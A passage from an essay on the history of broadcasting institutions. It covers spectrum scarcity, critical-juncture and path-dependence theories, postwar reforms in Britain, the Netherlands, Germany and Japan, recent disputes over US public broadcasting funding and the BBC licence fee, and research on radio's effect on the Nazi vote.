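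Later experience settles part of the argument. The United States began auctioning licences in 1994, and by the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 of them for $52.6 billion, by Hazlett and colleagues' count. The sales did not cause the chaos on the air that some of Coase's critics had expected. But the buyers had much better equipment than broadcasters had in 1927, a federal agency had already defined what they were buying, and Congress left radio and television stations out of the auctions.

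Frankfurter's "fixed natural limitation" was partly a matter of policy. The number of stations depended on how wide the band was, how much power each station used and how much interference listeners would tolerate. If General Order 40 had put twelve stations on each clear channel, as it did on the average shared one, those channels would have carried 480 stations instead of 40, but rural reception would have been worse. Property rights would not have removed this trade-off. If courts had applied the 50-kilohertz spacing from the Oak Leaves case to every station in one city, the band would have had room for only twenty of them.

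Interference forced states to have some rule about who could transmit on which frequency, but they could have used a regulator, a single operator or property rights. Moss and Fein note that no country chose a market in frequencies. If a market was workable, its rejection everywhere suggests that governments shared an interest in controlling who could address the public. But it may only show that nobody had sold spectrum before and few officials wanted to be first.

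### How good is the comparison?

Early radio resembles a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher give similar groups different treatments. The resemblance is imperfect, partly because institutions changed the technology. They built their choices into it, through sealed sets, loudspeakers on wires and clear channels for 50,000-watt transmitters. By 1930 a Soviet factory worker and an Iowa farmer were using different equipment. Comparisons work best for the years before about 1924, when most countries had similar equipment and had not yet adapted it to their own rules.

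The cases also influenced each other. The media historian Michele Hilmes argues that British and American broadcasting defined themselves against each other, and the Crawford Committee's rejection of the American system supports this. Canada's commissioners and Australia's Fisk also had both models in mind. Similarities that come from copying can look like effects of the technology, while differences that come from reacting against another country can make the technology seem less restrictive than it was. Britain, for example, might have chosen a system closer to the American one if it had known nothing of American radio.

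The table's eight countries are also too few to separate the possible causes. Even if each of the five decisions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations. The countries differed in size, wealth, religion, party politics and traditions of government older than radio, any of which might explain a given choice. The best-known cases may also exaggerate the variety. Williams thought that direct state regulation was the typical solution in western Europe, which would make Britain and the United States exceptions.

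Comparing two media inside one country avoids some of these problems. By the 1920s Britain's press had been independent for about a century. In 1927 anyone with enough money could start a newspaper, but only one organisation could broadcast. The same governments and voters accepted both arrangements, so national politics alone cannot explain the difference. The United States also licensed stations but not newspapers. In the Soviet Union the state controlled both, and the medium made much less difference. The limited spectrum seems to have mattered most in countries whose governments otherwise left publishers alone. Law may also account for some of the contrast, because British radio came under the Postmaster General's telegraph monopoly, which had never covered newspapers.

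## Did the first decisions settle the outcome?

If the technology left governments several workable options, something else must explain which ones they chose. The sociologist Paul Starr offers a political explanation in *The Creation of the Media* (2004). He argues that leaders made a few "constitutive choices" at formative moments, and that these choices set each medium on a path it followed for decades.

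### Starr's constitutive choices

Starr's evidence begins long before radio. In 1828 the United States had 74 post offices for every 100,000 people, while Britain had 17 and France had 4. Congress also set very low postage for newspapers, which in 1832 made up 95 per cent of the weight of the mail and brought in 15 per cent of its revenue. The United States was then neither a great power nor a leading centre of science, so Starr attributes its lead in communications to political decisions that followed the Revolution.

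For later media, Starr relies on comparison, arguing that Europeans and Americans put the same telegraph, telephone and radio to fundamentally different uses (Neem, 2004, *A Review of Paul Starr's The Creation of the Media*). In a passage quoted by Princeton University, he argues that communications bear so directly on the exercise of power that technology and economics alone cannot explain them. He also thinks the effects last. According to Kennedy (2005), in *300 year old liberal media*, Starr holds that the early bias towards commercial stations prevented modern public radio in America until the late 1960s.

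In his review of Starr's *The Creation of the Media*, the legal scholar Philip Weiser agrees that policy choices matter but thinks Starr neglects public-choice theory. According to that theory, companies use regulation to protect their profits and keep competitors out, so what looks like a political choice may be theirs. Another review of the book, on Freedom to Tinker, praises American policy for refusing to let the dominant companies in one medium control the next, citing AT&T's exclusion from radio. But AT&T gave up its station in a deal with RCA and kept the business of renting out wires, which looks more like companies dividing a market than a government policy.

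It is also unclear where a path begins. If the Revolution set American media on a course of private ownership, officials in the 1920s had less freedom to choose. A historian can trace almost any formative moment back to an earlier one. To show that the early radio decisions settled anything, we need a way to distinguish decisions that made a difference from those that continued an existing practice.

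### Testing the decisions

Capoccia and Kelemen argue in *The Study of Critical Junctures* that a critical juncture has to be short relative to the effects it explains. A decade can be a juncture for a result seen a century later, but not for one seen the next year. If a result has been growing steadily more likely for years, the moment it arrives is a tipping point rather than a critical juncture.

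A decision therefore has to pass three tests. The people making it must have had real alternatives, earlier conditions must not have forced the choice, and the effects must have lasted. Scholars disagree about the third test. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a volume edited by David Collier and Gerardo Munck, counts a juncture as critical only if it left a legacy that would not have existed otherwise. Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses, changes that people seriously considered but rejected. They add that a period can be a juncture for one institution but not for another. In broadcasting, a country could decide who would transmit years before it decided who would pay, so the tests apply to each decision separately.

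The earliest decision that might have settled the outcome was the return of American wireless to private hands. The Navy took over the country's commercial stations in 1917, and late in 1918 its Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make naval control permanent. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919, and the government gave the stations back the following year. Permanent naval control was a real alternative, since the Navy was already running the system, and American stations stayed mostly in private hands afterwards. But earlier conditions may well have decided the matter. The government also gave back the railways and telephone lines it had taken over for the war, so radio followed a general rule. Congress was also not thinking about broadcasting, and it settled only who would own transmitters.

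Britain's decision to have one broadcasting company in 1922 largely settled who could broadcast, but it settled much less about ownership and funding. The Post Office had been ready to license two companies until two executives privately agreed on one. The monopoly outlasted that company and had no domestic competitor until commercial television began in 1955. Listeners' fees, however, replaced royalties over the next two years, and public ownership came from a separate decision in 1926.

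In the United States, Congress came closer to protecting non-profit stations in 1927 than the final Radio Act suggests. Senator Wallace White of Maine, quoted in the Congressional Record (1934), recalled that the Senate's version of the bill gave preference in assigning frequencies to land-grant colleges, which states had founded with the help of federal land. House and Senate negotiators removed this preference because religious bodies and other groups were asking for the same treatment. The final Act favored neither the colleges nor commercial networks and left the choice to the new commission.

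The commission's 1928 reallocation meets all three tests more convincingly. The Davis amendment did not require forty clear channels or specify who should get them, and the commission had other plans to choose from. The networks soon dominated those channels, and Congress left the channels in place in 1934.

Australia's sealed-set scheme passes the first two tests but fails the third. The government could have chosen otherwise in 1923, and it abandoned the scheme within a year. The second decision, to replace the scheme with two classes of station, lasted much longer and shaped Australian radio. In 1932, listeners' fees were still supporting one group of stations and advertising another.

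### What officials inherited

Ashley finds that the causes of the British and American systems took shape between 1896 and 1920, earlier than any of these dates. The British Post Office had power over all telegraphy and extended it to wireless, while America usually left such services to regulated private owners. If he is right, the two countries had settled much about their broadcasting systems before anyone applied to broadcast.

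His account fits the American decision of 1919 very well. It also explains why Kellaway could turn applicants away in 1922 when Hoover could not. It explains less about the remaining questions. Australian and Canadian ministers had much the same power to refuse licences as the British Postmaster General, but Australia licensed competing stations in the same city and Canada let private stations dominate for a decade. In Britain, the Post Office's power would also have allowed it to license two companies instead of one.

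The American habit of private ownership also doesn't explain why the commission favoured companies over churches and trade unions, which were private owners too. What Ashley describes decided who had the power to choose and made state ownership unlikely in America, but it left open which private bodies would broadcast and how they would pay for it.

### Temporary arrangements

Many of the first arrangements were temporary, some by design. Congress gave the Radio Commission a year for its main work, and the British company's licence had an end date. Canada replaced its first public broadcaster after four years, and Japan merged its three separate stations less than 18 months after the first opened.

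Broadcasting took its lasting form years after it began. About eight years passed between KDKA's first broadcasts and General Order 40, more than four between the founding of the British company and the start of the corporation, and over ten between Idzerda's first programme and the Dutch decree on airtime. These are long periods for a critical juncture, and Capoccia and Kelemen warn that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely some constraint will limit people's choices again. In America the networks became a new constraint, because they grew up while Congress was still treating the commission as temporary.

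Some of the decisions that fixed the form of broadcasting looked technical. In 1926 a Dutch minister granted a second wavelength, which gave two religious associations a station of their own four years before the decree that divided up the airtime.

Senator Clarence Dill told the Senate in 1934 that Congress had drawn the American radio zones only to spread the seats on the commission across the country. After stations crowded into a few cities, the Davis amendment used the same zones to share out licences and power. The commission went further by giving each type of station a numerical value and each zone and state a "quota", a word that Dill said the law had never used. By 1934 some western states with very few stations could not get another because their zone had used up its quota. According to Dill, the commission had to refuse small towns even a 100-watt station that could not possibly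 have interfered with anyone.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people use the technology on a large scale and build economic and social arrangements around it.

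American network radio fits very well the idea that a technology is hard to change once it is established. In 1934 White told the Senate that a compulsory reallocation would go through the industry "like a tornado". Radio fits less well the idea that people know too little to steer a technology early on, because the early obstacle was more a lack of authority than a lack of knowledge. Nobody in 1922 knew whether advertising could pay for national radio, but members of Hoover's first conference already wanted to restrict it and had no power to do so.

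Canada's commissioners could learn from the American example, but by the time they reported in 1929, private stations were already established, which made change harder.

Britain and Australia both changed course with little difficulty, and neither government had to wait for perfect knowledge. Australia acted when hardly anyone had bought a sealed set, so few people depended on the existing arrangement or had much to lose. In Britain the company's licence was about to expire, which gave the government an agreed way out, and the directors did little to save the company.

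Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and managing "entrenchment", in which other things come to depend on a technology. He preferred systems of many small units to systems of a few large ones. American licences still lasted only six months in 1934, but these short terms did little to keep options open, because frequent renewals helped whoever had already invested most. The British licence lasted longer, but the government had an independent committee review the whole system before the licence expired.

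### If the Wagner-Hatfield amendment had passed

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a historian who calls a decision critical has to consider what would have happened if people had chosen another option available to them at the time. The 1934 amendment to reserve a quarter of American radio for non-profit broadcasters suits this exercise because the Congressional Record preserves both its text and the objections to it.

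The amendment was further from passing than the vote of 42 to 23 suggests. Of the 31 senators who did not vote, seven had their views recorded. Two supported the amendment and five opposed it, so their votes would have made the result 47 to 25.

The amendment would have cancelled every broadcasting licence and required the new commission to reallocate all frequencies, power and hours. Its sponsors first proposed a 90-day deadline, then extended it to six months so that existing licences could run out. Non-profit associations would have received a quarter of the facilities, which had to be as desirable as the commercial ones. Applied to the channels of 1928, that share would have been ten of the forty clear channels and about twelve of the other fifty.

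Money would have been the first difficulty. Dill said that a high-power station cost between $100,000 and $200,000 to build and about the same each year to run. Running ten of them would have cost up to $2 million a year, and the reformers' main grant was $40,000 a year. But the amendment would have let these stations sell airtime, and $2 million was less than 3 per cent of what advertisers were spending on radio. Dill replied that the stations would have to sell 60 to 75 per cent of their valuable hours to cover their costs and repay their construction loans. That estimate may be too high, because commercial owners who had lost their frequencies would have had transmitters to sell.

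Stations that sold so much time might have become effectively commercial. Senator Bennett Clark said that several supposedly religious or educational stations in Missouri had been businesses all along, and Senator James Couzens pointed out that the amendment did not require anyone to broadcast educational programmes. Senator Robert Wagner offered to accept tighter wording. The unions' station in Sydney, Australia, is some evidence that the mixture could work, since it had to earn its own income and still broadcast the unions' views.

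The commission would also have had to divide the reserved quarter. Dill expected disputes among Catholics, Protestants and Jews, and between state and private colleges. Another senator asked about atheists. The old commission had refused to make such choices in 1929. A new one would probably have favoured large churches, state universities and the main labour federations, much as the Dutch government favoured the established pillars over revolutionary socialists.

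The change would have greatly affected who could transmit, raising the non-profit share from 2 per cent to 25, but it would have had little effect on who paid. Commercial stations would have kept three-quarters of the facilities, and advertising would have supported much of the rest. For this reason, the proposal lost the vote of Simeon Fess, who had earlier tried to reserve channels himself.

The amendment's failure did not permanently shut out non-profit broadcasters. Macmillan's *Nonprofit Radio and NPR* describes two 1948 government rulings that helped them, one of which opened non-commercial licences to groups with no link to a church, college or union. The amendment would have given them a strong position at least fourteen years earlier, when few American homes had television.

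The college preference that Congress dropped in 1927 might have achieved more with less disruption. Many college stations were still on the air that year, so the commission could have protected them instead of finding money for new ones. A preference is weaker than a reserved share, and an unsympathetic commission could have interpreted it narrowly. But the preference would have taken very little from the networks, which were still small.

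## How hard were the institutions to change later?

Congress could have protected non-profit stations much more easily in 1927 than in 1934, by which time the networks had grown large. Economists and political scientists have explained how an arrangement can become harder to replace as people build on it, but they disagree about how often this keeps a bad arrangement in place. Broadcasting offers some good tests of this, because television gave governments new channels to hand out and the Second World War destroyed some of the old systems.

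### How a lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes people who choose one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose that radio stations choose one at a time, in random order, between two incompatible systems, A and B. For half of the stations A is worth 10 and B is worth 7, and for the other half A is worth 7 and B is worth 10. Each station that adopts a system makes it worth 1 more to every later station. At first each station picks the system that suits it. But once A is four stations ahead, its lead makes it worth 4 more relative to B, which outweighs the difference of 3 for stations that prefer B, so every later station chooses A.

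With these numbers, the two systems are equally likely to win, and it takes 16 stations on average for one to get four ahead. In one case out of eight, the first four stations decide the outcome. A government that wanted to keep B in use could do it cheaply by acting early. When A leads by four, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to win back the stations that prefer B, but when A leads by 24, the subsidy has to be more than 21.

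Neither system is better overall in this example, so nobody loses much. But people can also settle on the worse option. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an example in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone if more than thirty people adopted it. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B.

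*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies the model to government. It lists four conditions that Arthur thought produced this pattern: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about who will win. American network radio met all of them. A programme cost the same to make whether ten stations carried it or a hundred. Advertisers had to learn how to sell by radio. They paid more for a larger network, which could then afford better programmes and attract more stations. A station owner who expected the networks to last also had good reason to join one.

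### Politics and markets

Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets are. A customer who dislikes a product can buy another, but a law also binds the people who dislike it. Groups with power can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. It is often hard to tell whether a policy is working, and no competitor forces out a bad one. Changing course usually hurts politicians at once, while the benefits may come after they have left office. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, who did not want to spend political capital on a pension shortfall due in 2010 because it was "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers also make institutions hard to change in order to bind their successors. The BBC's ten-year charter did this to some extent, since it ran past at least one general election.

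In broadcasting, much of the investment at stake belonged to listeners. In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission moved FM, a newer kind of radio with better sound, to higher frequencies, which made several hundred thousand receivers useless. The commission could hardly have done the same to the older AM band, for which Americans had bought tens of millions of sets. American law gave stations no property in their frequencies, but the commission so seldom refused to renew a licence that stations acquired something close to a legal right to them. People who bought a station therefore paid for its frequency as well as its transmitter, and had a great deal to lose from any reallocation.

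None of this proves that a worse system survived. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that an early choice can persist without doing harm. It can also turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, in which case people still made the best decision available. Liebowitz and Margolis count a choice as an avoidable error only if people passed up another option that somebody knew, or could have found out, was worth the cost of choosing it.

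Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare in markets, because somebody can usually profit by correcting them. In Arthur's example, an owner of B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They also found that an early lead did not decide which video recorder format won. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. A rival format, VHS, then arrived with a four-hour recording time and outsold Betamax within months.

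Pierson accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis have a point about markets but doubts that it applies to politics, where nobody can patent a better broadcasting law or raise venture capital to introduce it. He also says that most social scientists want to know why a society took one path instead of another, whether or not anyone could have foreseen a better one. Liebowitz and Margolis concede part of this. The abstract of their *Path Dependence* (1998) reports no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets but adds that less is known about other settings.

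### Television goes to the radio broadcasters

In most countries, governments gave television to the organisations that already ran radio, even though it needed its own frequencies, transmitters and receivers and so should have been a good opportunity to start again. A British committee recommended in 1935 that the BBC should provide television, and the BBC opened a regular service the following year. When Dutch television began in 1951, the radio associations shared the airtime. In 1956 Australia reproduced radio's two classes of station in television, one run by the ABC and the other by commercial companies.

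In the United States, NBC and CBS opened the first commercial television stations in New York in July 1941. RCA, which owned NBC, had spent years developing television with money from radio. In 1948 the regulator stopped issuing permits for new stations while it worked out how to prevent interference. The freeze lasted until 1952 and unintentionally helped the incumbents. Many cities had only one or two stations during those years, and most of these preferred programmes from NBC or CBS, which could bring over performers and advertisers from radio. The DuMont network, whose owner made television sets and had no radio network, could not find enough stations and closed in 1956. The three commercial networks that survived had all started in radio.

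The incumbents therefore carried over their people, customers and legal position more than their equipment. In Britain the Post Office could sell a more expensive licence to people with television sets, as it did from 1946. A new organisation would have needed its own staff, funding and permission from the government. These needs resemble the high set-up costs that Arthur describes, but the government could have paid them and chose not to. That may have been the right choice, since nobody else in Britain had experience comparable to the BBC's in making programmes.

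### Britain gives up the monopoly and keeps the BBC

The BBC had the only broadcasting licence in Britain, but some listeners tuned in to foreign stations. Radio Luxembourg began broadcasting popular music and advertisements to Britain in 1933. It was especially popular on Sundays, when Reith's BBC offered mainly religion and serious music. British companies that could not advertise on radio at home bought airtime on it. The government disliked the station but could not close it because the transmitter was abroad.

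In January 1951, another official inquiry, chaired by Lord Beveridge, recommended that the BBC remain the only domestic broadcaster. One member, the Conservative politician Selwyn Lloyd, dissented because he thought no single body should have so much power over what people heard. He wanted competitors funded by advertising. Labour would probably have renewed the monopoly, but it lost the election that October.

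The new Conservative government had a majority of only 17, and a group of its backbenchers wanted commercial television. In May 1952 the government announced that it would renew the BBC's charter but allow some competition in television. Reith, now in the House of Lords, compared sponsored broadcasting to the arrival of smallpox and the Black Death. Supporters of commercial television formed the Popular Television Association, which had help from businesses that stood to gain, and opponents formed the National Television Council. The opponents gained a useful example in June 1953, when an American network interrupted its coverage of the Queen's coronation with advertisements and appearances by a chimpanzee.

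The government made large concessions to opponents of commercial television in the Television Act of July 1954. The Act set up a public body, the Independent Television Authority, which owned the transmitters and awarded regional contracts to private companies. Advertisers could buy time between programmes or in natural breaks, but they could not sponsor programmes. News had to be accurate and impartial. The new service, ITV, opened in London in September 1955 and ended the BBC's television monopoly. It resembled the BBC in some ways, although advertising paid for it.

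By 1957, viewers who could receive both the BBC and ITV spent close to three-quarters of their viewing time with ITV. But the BBC kept its charter, its stations and its licence income, and in 1962 another committee's poor opinion of ITV led the government to give the next television channel to the BBC. The BBC's domestic radio monopoly lasted until 1973.

The BBC's monopoly was fairly easy to end because no law guaranteed it. ITV also brought new money into broadcasting, so the government did not have to take any from the BBC. Changing the BBC's funding was much harder. In 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government asked a committee under the economist Alan Peacock whether the BBC should carry advertising. The ITV companies opposed the idea and defended the licence fee, since they would have had to share their advertisers with the BBC. The committee advised against advertising in 1986, partly because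 it expected that the BBC and ITV would then compete for the same audiences and offer a narrower range of programmes.

### The Dutch associations return

The Dutch system survived a much more violent interruption. In 1941 the German occupiers abolished the broadcasting associations, put a state broadcaster in their place and made listeners pay a fee. The government kept the fee after the liberation. Some ministers also wanted a single national broadcaster, which would have been easy to set up because the associations were already off the air, but the associations were back within two years. In 1947 they founded a joint organisation to run their shared facilities.

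The associations had lost their airtime and legal rights, so neither can explain why they came back. They still had the loyalty of their members and the support of the churches and political parties those members belonged to. These members, churches and parties were the organised beneficiaries that Pierson's theory predicts. On Liebowitz and Margolis's view, though, the restoration may not have been lock-in, because many Dutch people wanted their own broadcaster back.

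By the 1960s that loyalty was weakening. In 1964 a group of businessmen built a platform in the North Sea, outside Dutch territorial waters, and used it to broadcast commercial television. Many people bought aerials to watch it. The government sent police and troops to shut it down that December, but ministers could not agree whether to allow commercial television on land. The cabinet resigned over the question in February 1965.

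The next government compromised. It arranged for a separate foundation to sell advertisements and put them between the associations' programmes from 1967, and it let new associations apply for airtime if they had enough members. Supporters of the commercial North Sea station founded one called the TROS, which joined the old system and began broadcasting in 1966. The Broadcasting Act of 1967, which replaced the fixed shares of 1930, confirmed these arrangements. Viewers had to wait until 1989 for a commercial Dutch channel, which was officially based in Luxembourg.

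### New systems under occupation

Pierson accepts that a government can sometimes force a whole country to switch, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. He thinks this works mainly when switching takes little money or effort and the difficulty is getting everyone to switch at once. The victorious powers had much more freedom than such a government in Germany and Japan after 1945, because the old regimes had collapsed and nobody could openly defend Nazi radio.

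Each occupying power in Germany set up a kind of broadcasting it already knew. The British turned the station in Hamburg into a public corporation and put Hugh Greene of the BBC in charge. The Americans set up separate public broadcasters in the states of their zone and gave churches, unions and other groups seats on the boards. The Soviets put broadcasting in their zone under central state control. East and West Germany had shared one broadcasting system until 1945, so their later differences are strong evidence that politics could reshape broadcasting even after twenty years of radio.

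The West German arrangement outlasted the occupation. In 1960 the federal chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, tried to set up a television company under his government's control. Several states challenged this in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against him in February 1961. The court held that the states were responsible for programmes and that neither the government nor any single group could be allowed to dominate broadcasting. The states then founded the second channel, ZDF. Private television began only in 1984, alongside the public broadcasters. However, political parties gained more influence over the broadcasters' boards than the occupiers had intended.

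In Japan the Americans kept NHK but changed broadcasting law. Three laws passed in 1950 made NHK a public corporation with its own governors, allowed private stations funded by advertising, and gave supervision to an independent commission on the American model. The prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, had accepted the commission only under pressure from General MacArthur. The first private stations went on the air in September 1951. The occupation ended in April 1952, and that summer Yoshida's government abolished the commission and returned its powers to a ministry. One of the commission's last decisions was to approve a private television station backed by a newspaper owner before approving NHK's.

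NHK, its listener fee and the private stations have all lasted. The independent commission probably failed because hardly anyone in Japan depended on it. NHK's staff, the new station owners and their advertisers all had a reason to defend their part of the settlement, as did the German states that took Adenauer to court. The commission had only two years to win supporters, and the ministry wanted its old powers back.

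Both countries, however, had earlier broadcasting institutions to build on. Germany already had regional broadcasting companies in the 1920s, and Japan's NHK had existed since 1926. The occupiers' most durable reforms either restored an older structure or added to one that still existed.

### American reform on empty channels

The American government did break up NBC, which ran two national networks, the Red and the Blue. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that it would not license stations affiliated with a company that ran more than one network. NBC sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943, in the case where Frankfurter wrote about scarcity. RCA then sold the Blue network to Edward Noble for $8 million, and it became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). The breakup gave listeners a third large competitor but left the business model unchanged, since ABC sold airtime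 to advertisers just as NBC did.

Non-profit broadcasters did better on new frequencies than they had on old ones. In 1934 the Senate had refused to reserve a quarter of AM radio for them. In 1945 the commission reserved 20 of the 100 FM channels for non-commercial education, with much less opposition. Few people had FM receivers, so commercial owners gave up very little. By the end of the 1970s FM had a larger audience than AM, and channels that had seemed nearly worthless had become valuable.

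Television followed the same pattern, but with a smaller share of channels reserved for education. When the freeze ended in 1952, the commission set aside 242 of about 2,050 local channel assignments, or 12 per cent. Two-thirds of the reserved channels were in the UHF band, which most sets at the time could not receive. Many reserved channels stood empty for years. Reserving a channel kept others from using it, but a college still had to find the money to build and run a station.

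In the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967, Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to support stations and programmes. A private commission funded by the Carnegie Corporation had proposed a tax on television sets, with the proceeds going into a trust fund that politicians could not easily interfere with. Congress instead paid for the CPB out of the ordinary budget, so public broadcasting had to keep winning votes in Congress. President Nixon vetoed one funding bill in 1972, and later presidents proposed cuts.

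In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that took back $1.1 billion that Congress had already promised the CPB for the next two years. In January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that a year after the law, public stations were both reinventing themselves and anxious. South Dakota Public Broadcasting had laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her programme, then brought her back as a podcaster after listeners sent in donations. In *One year ago Congress killed the CPB* (McBride, 2026), NPR's public editor expects bigger changes to the radio network.

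The channels reserved in 1945 and 1952 have so far outlasted the federal money. Stations had built on the channels and raised most of their income from donors, sponsors, universities and state governments. Federal funding lasted almost six decades, a long time for an arrangement with no legal protection beyond the current budget, but a simple majority in each house of Congress was enough to end it.

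### Organisations, money and rules

Monopoly was one of the easier features to change. Japan gave it up in 1951, Britain in 1955 and West Germany in 1984. In each case the old broadcaster lost part of its audience but kept its main source of income, because the newcomers were funded by advertising. Rules on programmes and supervision also changed fairly often. Canada took the power to regulate private stations away from the CBC in 1958. In 1987 the American regulator dropped its 1949 rule that stations must cover controversial issues fairly. Such changes upset some people but rarely threatened an organisation's survival.

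Governments seldom closed a large broadcaster in peacetime. Several of the organisations that dominated radio in the 1930s, including the BBC, NBC, CBS, NHK and the CBC, were still major broadcasters when television replaced radio as the main domestic medium. They could use each new medium to keep their hold on the public, as Pierson would expect. Some of them were also good at their work, and it is hard to tell from the record how much each factor explains their survival.

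Funding was durable in a looser sense, because its main sources lasted while several governments changed how they collected the money. American commercial stations have always depended mainly on advertisers, and the main public broadcasters elsewhere have depended mainly on compulsory fees or taxes. Canada abolished its licence fee in 1953, Australia in 1974 and the Netherlands in 2000, and all three went on funding public broadcasting from taxes. Germany replaced its fee on receivers with a charge on every household in 2013. The strongest case for a locked-in licence fee is Britain, where it has survived since 1922.

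Britain is now deciding whether to change the BBC's licence fee. The BBC's current charter ends in December 2027. The licence costs £180 a year, and fewer households are paying it as they turn to streaming services. In *BBC Royal Charter Review* (UK Parliament, 2026), a House of Commons committee warns that without reform the BBC faces managed decline. The committee wants a lower fee that covers more than television, according to *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV* (Moss, 2026).

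One proposal would make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the BBC licence fee even if they never watch the BBC. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this would raise another £1.6 billion a year at the current price (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). By early December 2026, more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the proposal. The BBC's director general, Matt Brittin, told MPs that keeping the current model would lead to "a spiral of decline" in public service media (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*).

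The government had not chosen an option by 8 December. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said that day that ministers were considering a flat charge on every household, which she had rejected in July. She said they would publish their preferred option before Christmas. They had ruled out only full commercialisation and funding from general taxation, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026).

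This comes closer to lock-in than the fee's age does, because politicians and the BBC all want to change the present system, but every replacement would make some people pay more. Yet the options still under consideration would keep the BBC and make the public pay for it directly. Many people in Britain may simply prefer that to the alternatives, as the prime minister, Andy Burnham, evidently does. He told MPs that everyone in the country benefits from the BBC, however they end up paying for it.

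## Did the form of the institution change what radio did in politics?

The disputes over who should run broadcasting rested on a belief that radio could change how people voted. Germany is the best place to test that belief because the political content of its radio changed abruptly in 1929 and again in 1933, while transmitters and audiences grew gradually. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of much the same stations under different political direction.

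### German radio before Hitler

German broadcasting began as a mixture of public and private in 1923 and 1924, when the post office and private investors set up nine regional companies. The companies chose their own programmes at first, and a few tried political news, but within months a single agency, Dradag, was producing it for the whole country. Dradag gave five parties 15 minutes each before the election of May 1924, when Germany had about 16,000 registered listeners.

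This opening soon closed, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015). The interior minister feared what uncontrolled political broadcasting might do to the masses. The state bought a majority of Dradag, and its editors had to report in line with the government's position. By the election of December 1924, more than 460,000 listeners were registered, but no candidate got airtime. From 1925, the Postal Ministry held most of the votes in the national company above the regional ones. A 1926 regulation banned political content altogether. The ban kept the parties off the air for three years, but it also left them with no right to airtime that they could defend later.

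The government broke its own rule in 1929, when ministers went on the radio to oppose a referendum that the Nazis and other right-wing parties had forced against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. After that, political talks and news became more frequent and usually favoured the government. In the 1930 campaign, every major party except the Nazis and the Communists got airtime. In the spring 1932 presidential election, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could use the radio, although Hitler was his main opponent. Franz von Papen, a conservative who became chancellor that June and was trying to win the Nazis' support, let them speak three times before the July election, while government representatives spoke 16 times. The Nazis got no airtime before the November election.

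In guidelines of July 1932, Papen also told stations to address the listener as a member of a "natural national order" and to strengthen the nation's political will (reprinted in Fischer, 1932, *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters (July 1932)*). Later that year he nationalised the regional companies and put radio under the interior ministry. Commissioners monitored every broadcast, and ministers received a daily "Government Hour" for supposedly unpolitical speeches.

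Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazi Wilhelm Frick became interior minister. Earlier governments had made political capture, the takeover of an information institution by a government or party for its own ends, unusually easy. The Postal Ministry's votes already tied control of the companies to control of the government. One national source of political news was simpler to take over than nine. The campaigns of 1929 to 1932 had established that ministers could use the radio while their opponents stayed silent. Papen had also removed the private shareholders and installed the censors.

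In the five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933, Nazi politicians spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years. Hitler, who had never before been allowed to broadcast, made 16 of the 28 appearances. His coalition partner, the nationalist DNVP, had 12 appearances, and the other parties had none.

The Nazis had also tried to gain influence through listeners. *Propaganda and National Power* (Hadamovsky 1933), a Nazi account by a man who became one of the regime's broadcasting chiefs, describes a national listeners' federation that Nazis, nationalists and veterans' groups founded in 1930. The Nazis organised about 3,000 listening rooms within it and overthrew its nationalist board in December 1931. The federation demanded the "immediate and unlimited politicization" of radio, but controlling it gained the party hardly any airtime. Unlike Dutch listeners'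 associations, which had a legal share of the transmitters, German ones could only petition the people who ran them.

### Measuring the effect on votes

Adena and colleagues compared election results across more than 900 districts where radio signals varied in strength. They predicted reception in each district from the position, frequency and power of each transmitter, using an engineering model of how distance and hills weaken a signal. They used subscription records from 1931 to convert signal strength into the share of households likely to have a radio. They then related that share to the change in the Nazi vote from one election to the next, allowing for differences in population, religion, occupation, unemployment, region and earlier voting.

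The association between radio and the Nazi vote changed direction with the programmes. Radio made no detectable difference in 1928, when it carried no politics. In September 1930, each additional percentage point of households with radio was associated with 0.217 points less growth in the Nazi share of the vote. In March 1933, it was associated with 0.128 points more growth. Districts with good reception differed from the rest in many ways, since the post office put transmitters near large cities, but if those differences explained the result, they should have pushed the Nazi vote in the same direction each time. New transmitters cannot explain the reversal either, because it appeared even when the researchers used the 1928 signal map for both elections.

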